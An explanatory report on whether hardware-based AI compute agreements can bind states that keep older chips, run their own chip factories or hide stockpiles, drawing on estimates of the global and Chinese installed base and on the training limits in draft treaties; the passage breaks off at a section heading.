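# Can hardware-based AI agreements bind a state that has older chips, its own chip factories or a hidden stockpile?

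## What a hardware-based commitment binds, and what it leaves out

A hardware-based AI agreement is a proposed form of arms control in which the chips that train and run AI systems help uphold limits governments have accepted. For example, two states might agree that neither will train a model above a certain size without the other's consent. Each would want evidence that the other is complying, but ordinary inspection would expose code, data and designs that both want to keep secret. A device attached to the chip could provide evidence about the computation while keeping the rest private.

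The relevant chips are AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend series. They do the arithmetic of AI models, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, much faster than a general-purpose processor can. Developers use them both to train models and to run them. Training a model means feeding it enormous amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Running a model means applying the finished weights to a user's request. A large training run occupies thousands of accelerators for weeks or months, while one copy of a finished model can run on a few.

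Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An H100 chip peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. Analysts often express a chip's capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), which is its peak speed divided by that of one H100. At peak speed, 10²⁴ FLOP would take one H100 about 32 years and a thousand of them about twelve days. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of the time waiting for data and for each other.

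Proposed agreements usually set a compute threshold, an amount of computation or capacity above which they forbid or monitor an activity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a threshold. The strictest, a 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor clusters of about 16 H100s or more. The two most permissive start their bans at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher.

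Drafters of AI agreements focus on hardware because it is scarce and, unlike code and model weights, hard to copy. AI accelerators depend on very few suppliers. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins processor to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that most training chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten list these bottlenecks and conclude that monitors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to the data center.

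### A processor, an enclosure and a set of rules

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in or attached to a chip that reports, limits or blocks the chip's use. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe an ambitious version, FlexHEG, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. FlexHEG exists only as a design. They are confident that some variant is feasible, but expect the physical security and verification methods to take several years.

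In this design, a second chip, the guarantee processor, sits between the accelerator and the outside world and has access to all data and instructions that pass in either direction. It signs statements with its private cryptographic key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that a statement came from that device and that nobody altered it on the way. If a state wants to show that a training run stayed below a compute limit, each guarantee processor records how much computation its accelerator does. The devices then exchange signed messages and together produce one statement that training the model took less than a given number of FLOP. The statement does not reveal the exact figure, the data or the training method.

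The guarantee processor has to be fast enough to run these checks alongside the accelerator. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the technical companion study, adds a secure source of random numbers and a reliable clock to the requirements. Without a reliable clock, the owner could stop a license from expiring by keeping the device's date set before the expiry date.

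The accelerator, memory and guarantee processor sit inside a secure enclosure. If someone tries to open it, sensors trigger a response that wipes the secret information, including the signing key, so the chip can no longer prove anything about itself. The response could also be designed to blow many microscopic fuses, which would permanently disable the accelerator.

Firmware determines what the guarantee processor checks, and the parties can change that firmware as AI methods change. The chip's owner alone or a quorum of states could set the rules. To keep chips from running old firmware for long, Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor block the accelerator unless the chip's owner installs an update at regular intervals, such as every three months.

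### Verification and enforcement

The same hardware can support two kinds of agreement. Under verification, the chip produces proof of what it did, and other governments decide how to respond. A state can still run a forbidden computation, but if it does so on a covered chip (one that carries a working mechanism), it cannot produce the proof that the others expect. Under enforcement, the guarantee processor blocks the forbidden computation. Petrie and colleagues see the advantage of enforcement where punishment fails, either because the offender is indifferent to it, as a terrorist group may be, or because the offender is a state strong enough to resist it. Enforcement requires a government to accept rules inside its own data centers that it cannot change alone.

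Both versions still need states to prefer staying in. Petrie and colleagues summarize a simple game-theoretic model in which an agreement is stable under three conditions. The others must detect a defector early enough to keep its chance of winning the race at 75% or less. The participants must put the chance of catastrophe in an uncoordinated race at 10% or more, and they must not value victory at more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. As a rough check, if the existing balance is worth 1 and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0, defection is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, which is break-even. The 75% limit is the condition most at risk here, because it depends on quick detection, and a state that trains on chips nobody knows about has a good chance of delaying detection.

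### Chips, not states

A hardware mechanism binds a state only to the extent that the state's computing power sits on chips that have the mechanism. With FlexHEG, a state could show that a particular set of devices has never trained a model above some threshold. To conclude that the state has kept its promise, the other parties must also know that it has no other chips, or too few to matter, and the covered chips contain no information about that. Enforcement has the same limit, since a rule that blocks a training run on one cluster has no effect on a cluster without the mechanism.

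Coverage is the share of all AI-relevant computing power that comes from covered chips. Even with 99% coverage, a state with a million H100e has 10,000 H100e free of any control. How close to complete the coverage must be is disputed, and depends partly on the agreement's purpose. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that uncovered chips are irrelevant to a narrow promise about specific actors and specific computing resources, but matter when the aim is a global norm on AI development. They think most real policy goals need some assurance of this wider kind.

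A state can keep computing power outside the mechanism in three ways.

The first is to keep using older chips, meaning accelerators made before the mechanism existed. This need not involve deceit, since the chips remain uncovered even if the state declares all of them to the other parties, unless someone manages to add controls later.

A state with its own chip industry can also make accelerators without the mechanism after the agreement begins, in a hidden factory or in a known one whose output it underreports.

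A state hoards chips by buying or making them before the agreement takes effect and then leaving some out of its declaration. The hoarded chips may well be older ones, but the difficulty is that the other parties don't know they exist, whereas they know where declared older chips are and lack a way to control them.

A state that uses uncovered chips doesn't have to break a covered one. Aarne and Petrie treat tampering as a separate kind of attack, in which a state corrupts the production of the mechanism, diverts covered chips to a secret site and opens them there, or compromises them where they are installed. The number of chips it must compromise depends on its aim. Training a forbidden model takes many, breaking the rules on fine-tuning or deployment takes a few, and smuggling a powerful model out of the protected hardware may take just one. The state would then need only enough uncovered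 chips to run the smuggled model, so even a modest stock would be useful.

A state can also leave the agreement openly. If the agreement relies only on verification, the state can leave by no longer supplying proofs. Enforcement makes leaving harder, because covered chips could stop working without updates signed by other states. Even so, Petrie and colleagues concede that states able to make chips could leave gradually by resuming production without the mechanism, so no ruleset binds them permanently. A state cheating in secret might use the same factory, but when a state leaves openly, the others know the date from which they can respond.

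### Where the three routes fall

Koopmanschap and Barten divide upholding an agreement into three problems. Preventing escape from control means ensuring that no monitored facility breaks the rules. Preventing uncontrolled acquisition means ensuring that all relevant new chips end up in monitored facilities. Detecting hidden capacity means finding the relevant chips that already exist outside monitored facilities.

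A state that tampers with its chips is trying to escape the agreement's controls. A state with its own factories can acquire new chips, which become hidden capacity if monitors miss them as they leave the factory. Hoarded chips are hidden capacity from the start, because the state acquires them when no regime exists to track them. Older chips raise the problem of escape if the state declares them, but someone must first find any that it conceals.

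Of the three problems, Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden capacity the most likely to become unmanageable as thresholds fall, but they find that existing proposals concentrate on escape. They consider escape comparatively tractable because inspectors can watch each chip in a known building and, as a last resort, cut the power. This assessment excludes legacy chips without built-in security, and they call it an open question whether instruments outside the chip can verify every such case. Their argument therefore has the least support for declared older chips, unless those chips are switched off, even though this looks like the easiest of the three routes to control.

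They also observe that if monitors catch all new chips, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. This saves money, but if a state's hidden stockpile escapes that first search, tracking new chips is unlikely to expose it later. As a last resort, they propose halting production at any factory that monitors cannot track. They leave aside how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which is the difficulty when the suspected state owns the factory.

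### What exists in December 2026

Nvidia's data-center chips already have parts of such a mechanism. Each chip gets a digital certificate during manufacture, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese report that draws on The Register. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software collects readings such as power draw, temperature and network delay, signs them with that certificate and sends them to an Nvidia server.

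The delay before a chip replies gives its rough location, because no signal travels faster than light. If the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip is at most 150 kilometers away. An operator can add delay but cannot remove it, so a short delay is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a long one reveals little about its location. When Nvidia piloted this kind of location check in late 2025, it planned to start with its newest generation, Blackwell, and was examining whether the older Hopper and Ampere chips could support it, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025).

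This is narrow verification without enforcement. It covers a chip's identity, condition and location, but does not prove that a training run stayed under a limit. Jacobs writes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software cannot disable a chip.

Fleet Intelligence also covers only about half a percent of the world's frontier AI chips. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips, while Koopmanschap and Barten, using data from the research group Epoch AI, count 20.2 million worldwide. Nvidia at first let customers decide whether to use the tool, but on 30 November 2026 it announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, must use it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new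 strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who fail to comply.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would make checks on exported chips a legal duty. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. The committee's text gives the Commerce Secretary a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism", a term that includes periodic on-site audits, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). This version does not oblige manufacturers to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). News summaries still tend to describe the bill as a tracking mandate.

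The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review.

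Supporters want to attach the bill to the annual defense authorization act. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described that act's prospects as uncertain. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that Congress was still considering the chip legislation on 3 December. Even if the bill passes, the duty would apply to chips that are exported or change hands abroad. It would not cover American data centers or the accelerators that China makes for itself.

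A mutual commitment would have to cover both. The interstate agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare are all proposals, and four of the eight texts describe verification methods without drafting a complete agreement.

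## How many AI chips already exist, and who holds them

How much computing power older chips could keep outside an agreement depends on the installed base, meaning all AI accelerators that exist and still work. At the end of 2025, the installed base had a capacity of about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e). That total follows from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100e, or roughly a quarter of the world's capacity. Epoch AI has to estimate these numbers because chip companies do not consistently publish how many accelerators they sell.

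### From company accounts to a number of chips

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates Nvidia's and AMD's chip sales by splitting each company's reported revenue between products, then dividing each product's revenue by its estimated average price. This takes much guesswork for AMD, which reports one figure for a division that also sells ordinary server processors. The AMD estimate relies mainly on the company's statement that its AI accelerators brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. It then uses analysts' prices, such as $10,000 to $15,000 for the MI300X model. At $12,500 each, $430 million of MI300X revenue would mean about 34,000 chips.

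Counting the other makers' chips requires different methods. Google buys its own accelerators, called TPUs, through the chip designer Broadcom, so You et al. start from Broadcom's AI revenue and a model of what each TPU costs to produce. Amazon's Trainium2 chips are harder to count. For these, they start from two data-center campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, that hold about 1.3 million of the chips. They judge this to be about half of all Trainium2 chips and settle on a range of 2 to 3 million. For Huawei, they rely on outside analysts, whose estimates of its 2025 output of the Ascend 910C range from about 300,000 to 653,000.

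For most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. The data start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other manufacturers covered, and they leave out smaller manufacturers.

Epoch AI assigns the chips to owners by combining company disclosures, capital spending, press reports and analysts' estimates. Its *AI Chip Owners* notes that sellers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, so some chips in the count have not reached a data center. The count excludes unsold chips in Nvidia's own inventory, although an agreement would have to account for them.

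Rented chips count toward the holdings of the cloud company that owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore hold very few, although Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Ownership is the more useful measure for a hardware agreement because a company that rents chips cannot fit devices to them in someone else's building.

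### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Epoch AI measures peak speed in 8-bit operations per second. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Using 16-bit operations instead would rarely change the count, because most chips run 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

The H100e unit ignores memory size, memory bandwidth and software, which also matter. For example, Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with US export rules, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of them. These count as only 224,000 H100e because each has about 15% of an H100's speed. But the H20 has unusually high memory bandwidth, and running a language model depends heavily on how fast the chip can read the weights from memory. ChinaTalk considers the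 H20 arguably better than the H100 for that job. The unit may overstate Huawei's chips, since it is unclear how much of their rated speed they deliver in practice.

The choice of unit can double a country's apparent share. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's ownership data and puts China at about 11% of the world total measured by electrical power, but just over 5% measured in H100e. This is partly because an H20 has 15% of an H100's speed but draws 400 watts, compared with the H100's 700. H100e is a reasonable guide to what a stock of chips could train, but it understates how many copies of a finished model some of those chips could run.

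### Who owns the 20 million

According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the same data's total of 20.2 million "chips" into 15.7 million traced to named companies, 1.12 million in Chinese hands and 3.36 million with other owners. These figures are in H100e, not physical chips. The purchases of Nvidia, AMD and Huawei models that ChinaTalk lists for China, largely from Epoch AI's data, add up to about 3.2 million physical chips, nearly three times Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for China. Converted to H100e, they come to 1.16 million, which is close to that figure.

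The distinction also affects estimates of how much of the world's capacity Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers, because its roughly 100,000 chips are physical ones. If all of them were B200s, a recent Nvidia model worth about 2.5 H100e each, they would make up over 1% of the total rather than half a percent.

The remaining 3.36 million H100e, about 17% of the total, are grouped under other owners. Many belong to smaller companies whose names are known, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner, which leaves room for hidden facilities. Even a known owner may keep its chips in an unknown place. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the world total, although it looked only for large ones.

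An agreement between states would depend more on where the chips are than on who owns them, because a government can protect or seize any chips on its territory. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there.

### Four estimates for China

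China's total is the hardest to estimate because many of its chips arrived in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates these chips separately from legal purchases. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published two estimates, one based on chip supply and the other on demand.

| Estimate, to about the end of 2025 | What it includes | Central value (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
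|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, recorded sales | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips sold to Chinese customers | 1.1 million | not given |
| Epoch AI, smuggling | Chips moved into China against US export controls | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk, supply | Legal, smuggled, domestic and rented capacity | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |
| ChinaTalk, demand | Chips needed to serve China's AI workloads | 2.8 million | 1.9 to 5.6 million |

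The smuggling estimate uses evidence from both ends of the trade. On the export side, Epoch AI lists cases from indictments and press investigations involving a total of about 157,000 chips, or nearly 300,000 H100e. Two cases account for most of these chips. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

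The model then scales these cases up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is detected (range 10% to 80%), based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This assumption adds more uncertainty than any other on the export side. A second estimate, from the Chinese side, multiplies the number of gray-market sellers by the number of chips each one sells. The two approaches give medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100e, and a weighted blend gives 660,000.

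ChinaTalk estimates 452,000 smuggled H100e, with a range from about 194,000 to 1.3 million. Its agreement with the other estimate is weaker evidence than it seems, because both borrow from a model that Grunewald and Fist built at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The estimates can also change a lot with new information. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro case became public.

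Trade statistics provide evidence of chip smuggling that does not depend on catching smugglers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips on that route alone.

ChinaTalk's supply total is larger than Epoch AI's mainly because it includes about 1.03 million H100e that Chinese companies rent in other countries. A government could not keep those chips out of an agreement that the host country had joined. Of the remaining 1.8 million H100e, 460,000 were bought legally from abroad, 452,000 were smuggled and 904,000 came from domestic makers. Epoch AI's recorded and smuggled chips also total about 1.8 million H100e, but Epoch AI counts more smuggled capacity, while ChinaTalk adds about 200,000 H100e from Chinese makers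 other than Huawei.

ChinaTalk bases its demand estimate on workloads. It calculates that serving all of China's AI users would keep 237,000 H100e running continuously. It assumes that installed chips are busy 55% of the time, which raises the requirement to 431,000, and adds 128,000 for training, for a total of about 558,000 H100e. This is the minimum that could do the observed work. ChinaTalk then divides the minimum by 20%, its guess at the share of all the chips China has bought that are doing anything at a given moment, to reach a central estimate of 2.8 million. Varying that share from 30% to 10% gives a range of 1.9 to 5.6 million. The minimum and the central estimate are sometimes mistakenly presented as the ends of the range.

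This last step seems to correct for idle chips twice, since the 558,000 already include them. Averaged over a year, about 271,000 H100e are in use, 34,000 of them for training. Dividing the 271,000 by 20% gives about 1.4 million, with a range from 0.9 to 2.7 million. After this correction, ChinaTalk's two totals no longer match, though it treats their match as a sign that both may be roughly right. The demand estimate still rules out a very small Chinese stock but does little to narrow the range.

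According to a reader's comment on the supply article in ChinaTalk, a Chinese government speech put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025. That would be about 1.6 million H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 performs about one petaFLOP/s (10¹⁵ FLOP/s).

### What the error does to a treaty baseline

An agreement would need a baseline, an agreed inventory of the chips each party has at the start. If China declared 1.4 million H100e, that would match its recorded purchases plus the low end of the smuggling estimate. But at the high end, China would have about 2.7 million H100e, and the declaration would omit nearly half of them. No one could tell from public estimates which case was true. The difference of 1.3 million H100e equals about 80,000 clusters of 16 H100s, the size at which the strictest draft agreement would begin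 monitoring.

The Chinese government might not know how many AI chips are in China. Private companies bought many of the smuggled chips through brokers, and Epoch AI points out that selling them is legal inside China. The government would therefore have to search for chips within the country before it could declare an accurate total.

China would have a similar problem with the United States. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google's TPUs alone runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e, and that 1.4 million range is larger than all of China's recorded purchases. The US government could order Google to report the exact number, but China would still need a reason to believe the report. Intelligence agencies may have better figures than the public ones, but a government that relies on secret evidence has difficulty proving a violation to others.

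### How quickly new chips outweigh old ones

Some of this uncertainty would matter less over time if old chips became a small share of the world's total capacity. Suppose that from some date every new chip carries a mechanism, and that total capacity grows by a factor g each year. If the old stock stays the same, its share of the total after t years is 1/gᵗ. If g is 2.3, old chips make up 19% of the total after two years and 8% after three.

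Estimates of g have come down. In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that total capacity had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. In October 2026 it reported that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. It also found signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, the total eventually grows at that rate too, so 2.5 is a reasonable current value for g. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a similar figure, growth of 2.6 times in a year.

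| Years after all new chips are covered | g = 1.5 | g = 2.3 | g = 2.5 | g = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 43% | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | 44% | 19% | 16% | 9% |
| 3 | 30% | 8% | 6% | 3% |
| 5 | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0.3% |

Growth in AI computing capacity has already shrunk older chips' share of the total. Epoch AI's quarterly data add up to about 1.6 million H100e delivered before 2024. Two years later, those chips made up only 8% of the world total, because capacity had grown about 3.6-fold a year.

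The formula assumes that every new chip has a mechanism. If 5% of new capacity lacks one, the uncovered share can never fall below 5%. China's own chip production would also set a minimum if it stayed outside the agreement, but that minimum would be low at present. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026.

World averages also hide differences between countries. China's share of recorded capacity has been falling, which means its stock has grown more slowly than the world's. If China's capacity multiplied by 1.5 each year, old chips would still make up 30% of it after three years. Most of the new chips that reduce the old chips' share of world capacity would be in American data centers. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than either estimate of all the AI chips in China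 at the end of 2025.

### The old stock itself

Adding new chips reduces the old chips' share of the total without removing any of them. If every new chip had carried a mechanism from the start of 2026, the world would still have close to 20 million uncovered H100e at the end of 2028, and China would still have most of its 1.8 million. A state that wants to train a forbidden model needs a certain number of chips, and covered chips added elsewhere don't change how many uncovered ones it has. The falling share does help by limiting how far a cheating state could get ahead of rivals that use the much larger covered stock.

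Manufacturers are not yet fitting a full mechanism to any chip, and the stock of chips without one grows by the factor g in each of the several years that Petrie and colleagues expect development to take. At 2.5 times a year, the 20 million H100e of late 2025 would become 50 million by the end of 2026 and about 310 million by the end of 2028. If every new chip shipped with a mechanism from then on, the old chips' share would still fall to 6% in three years, as in the table, but it would represent nearly 16 times as much uncovered capacity as if shipping had begun in 2026. Growth may well slow before the end of 2028, since capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI.

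An agreement that limits chip production also slows the dilution of old chips. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include production caps, and in the worst case Koopmanschap and Barten's own regime would halt the production of new chips. If all production stopped, g would fall to 1 and old chips' share of the total would stay the same. With g at 2.5, the past year's production accounts for 60% of the existing stock. If output were frozen at that rate, old chips would make up 36% of the total after three years, instead of the 6% expected if g stayed at 2.5. Drafters who want to limit the world's computing power therefore cannot also expect new chips to dilute the old ones quickly. They would have to add controls to the old chips, keep them under inspection or destroy them.

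There is little evidence about how fast old chips fail. Epoch AI does not deduct retired chips from its totals. It says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, that the exact figures are controversial, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use. Deducting them would make little difference to the world total, which would have been only 8% lower if every chip delivered before 2024 had failed. ChinaTalk does not deduct burnt-out chips either. It adds that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, which might shorten their lives unless other engineers can repair them.

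If a fraction f of the old chips fails each year, their share after t years becomes ((1 − f)/g)ᵗ. Suppose, for illustration, that f is 10%. With g at 2.5, the old share after three years falls to 4.7% instead of 6.4%, so failures add little to the dilution from growth. Over the same three years, 20 million H100e would shrink to 14.6 million. After a production halt, only failures would reduce the old stock, and at 10% a year they would take between six and seven years to halve it.

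Retirement removes old chips even less reliably than failure does. Data-center owners often replace working chips because newer ones do more computation for the same electricity. The old chips can then go to smaller buyers or into storage, where other governments would find them harder to trace.

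## What a state could train on uncovered chips

Whether an uncovered stock threatens an agreement depends on what a state could do with it. For training, a short formula gives a first answer:

C = N × P × u × t

Here C is the computation in FLOP, N the number of chips, P the peak speed of one chip, t the length of the run in seconds, and u the utilization, the share of peak speed that goes into useful work. One H100, with a peak of 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, does about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization.

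| H100s | Computation in 90 days (FLOP) | Known run for comparison (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1 × 10²³ | Covenant-72B, 4.8 × 10²³ |
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3, 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵; Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵ |

The figures for known runs come from Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) implies that a larger run, xAI's Grok 4, used on the order of 10²⁶ FLOP, and adds that the computation used in frontier training has been growing about fivefold a year. A state with 100,000 uncovered H100s could therefore match the largest runs of 2025, though perhaps not those of 2026. With 10,000, it could repeat the largest runs of 2023 and 2024,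 and better training methods would give it a more capable model for the same computation.

A state would need text as well as chips. Rahman notes that runs of 10²⁶ FLOP and above require tens of trillions of distinct tokens (word fragments) of good text, more than developers have so far gathered from the open web. A state without enough text would have to train on some of it more than once and accept a somewhat weaker model.

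### Which stocks could break which limits

Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate the limits in the four proposals that give exact ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the lowest. The other three are by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre.

| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing starts at | Ban on training starts at | H100s that reach the ban in 90 days |
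|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP, or more than 16 H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | not specified | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 320,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 320,000 |

In 90 days, training on 100 H100s would not exceed the limit in any of the bans on new training. Training on 1,000 would exceed the strictest limit, and training on 10,000 would also exceed Al Ramiah and colleagues' limit. Even 100,000 would not reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Using 8-bit arithmetic would double every total but would not push any of the four stocks over another limit. Training for a year would make more difference, taking 100 H100s past 10²⁴ FLOP, 1,000 past 10²⁵ and 100,000 past 10²⁷.

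The two most permissive proposals also cap computing speed. Miotti and colleagues set the cap at the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s. A cluster of that size would need nearly eight years at 40% utilization to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so the speed cap is their proposal's main constraint on training. Aguirre's cap is ten times higher, and a cluster at that limit could reach the same total in less than ten months.

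A 90-day training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take less than a fifth of China's estimated 1.8 million H100e, while a run of 10²⁴ FLOP over the same period would take about one chip in 5,600. Low and high estimates of China's holdings differ by 1.3 million H100e, about four times what the larger run needs. But these chips are of many types and belong to many owners, and a state that put hundreds of thousands of them into one project would have to take them from commercial work.

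Scher and colleagues set their monitoring threshold at 16 H100s so that a smaller cluster could not practically do enough training to break the ban. They calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, if the chips train in 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization, the same chips would need 18 days and about five years. This reasoning holds only if each small cluster works alone.

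### What older chips lack

Older accelerators are slower. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a little under a third of the H100's speed. By the same formula, 10,000 A100s would do about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, just below the threshold of Al Ramiah and colleagues' ban. In a year they would do as much computation as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

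The H100's speed advantage over the A100 grows with low-precision arithmetic. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so an H100 training in 8 bits is about six times as fast as an A100 training in 16 bits. The owner of A100s can still train the same model, but the run takes longer.

Memory limits which models a group of chips can hold. The weights of a model with 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes in 16-bit form, so storing them requires at least eleven chips with 80 gigabytes each. Training requires several times more memory, because the chips must also store the corrections they compute at each step. Developers therefore split the model across many chips. A chip's age is a poor guide to whether it has enough memory. The larger version of the A100 has 80 gigabytes, as much as an H100, whereas Google's TPU v6e, which is newer than both and almost as fast as an H100, has only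 32.

When a model is split across chips, they must exchange data over the links between them. As more chips join a run, they have to exchange more data per second, and past some point they spend most of their time waiting for it. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts that point at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a three-month run with current technology. This is 20 times the highest threshold for a ban in any of the four proposals, so the links in modern clusters would not prevent a state from breaking any of these bans. Slower links reduce u in the formula and lower the feasible size of a run. A run becomes impractical when adding chips no longer shortens it.

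Old chips also use more electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites a figure that performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a chip three years older needs roughly four times the energy for the same computation. A site with 5,000 H100s already draws about 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes. A government can afford the extra power, but drawing more of it makes a secret site easier to find.

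Hardware failures also slow training. Meta recorded 419 of them in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, or about one for every 50,000 hours of chip use. At that rate, a run on 10,000 chips would have a failure every five hours. Developers regularly save their progress and resume from the last copy, so a state with spare parts could keep the run going.

How slow is too slow depends on how fast everyone else is improving. If a run takes too long, a rival can start later with better chips, better methods and more money, and still finish with a better model. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth starting:

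T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency and investment, expressed as continuous rates. At current growth, T is about four and a half months. Under a strict agreement, Rahman assumes that hardware performance per dollar would grow by 6% a year, software efficiency by 50% and investment by 3%, which raises T to 740 days. A run of that length needs about an eighth as many chips as a 90-day run with the same total compute. An agreement that slows AI progress would therefore make old, slow chips more useful to a state that cheats.

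### Training across several sites

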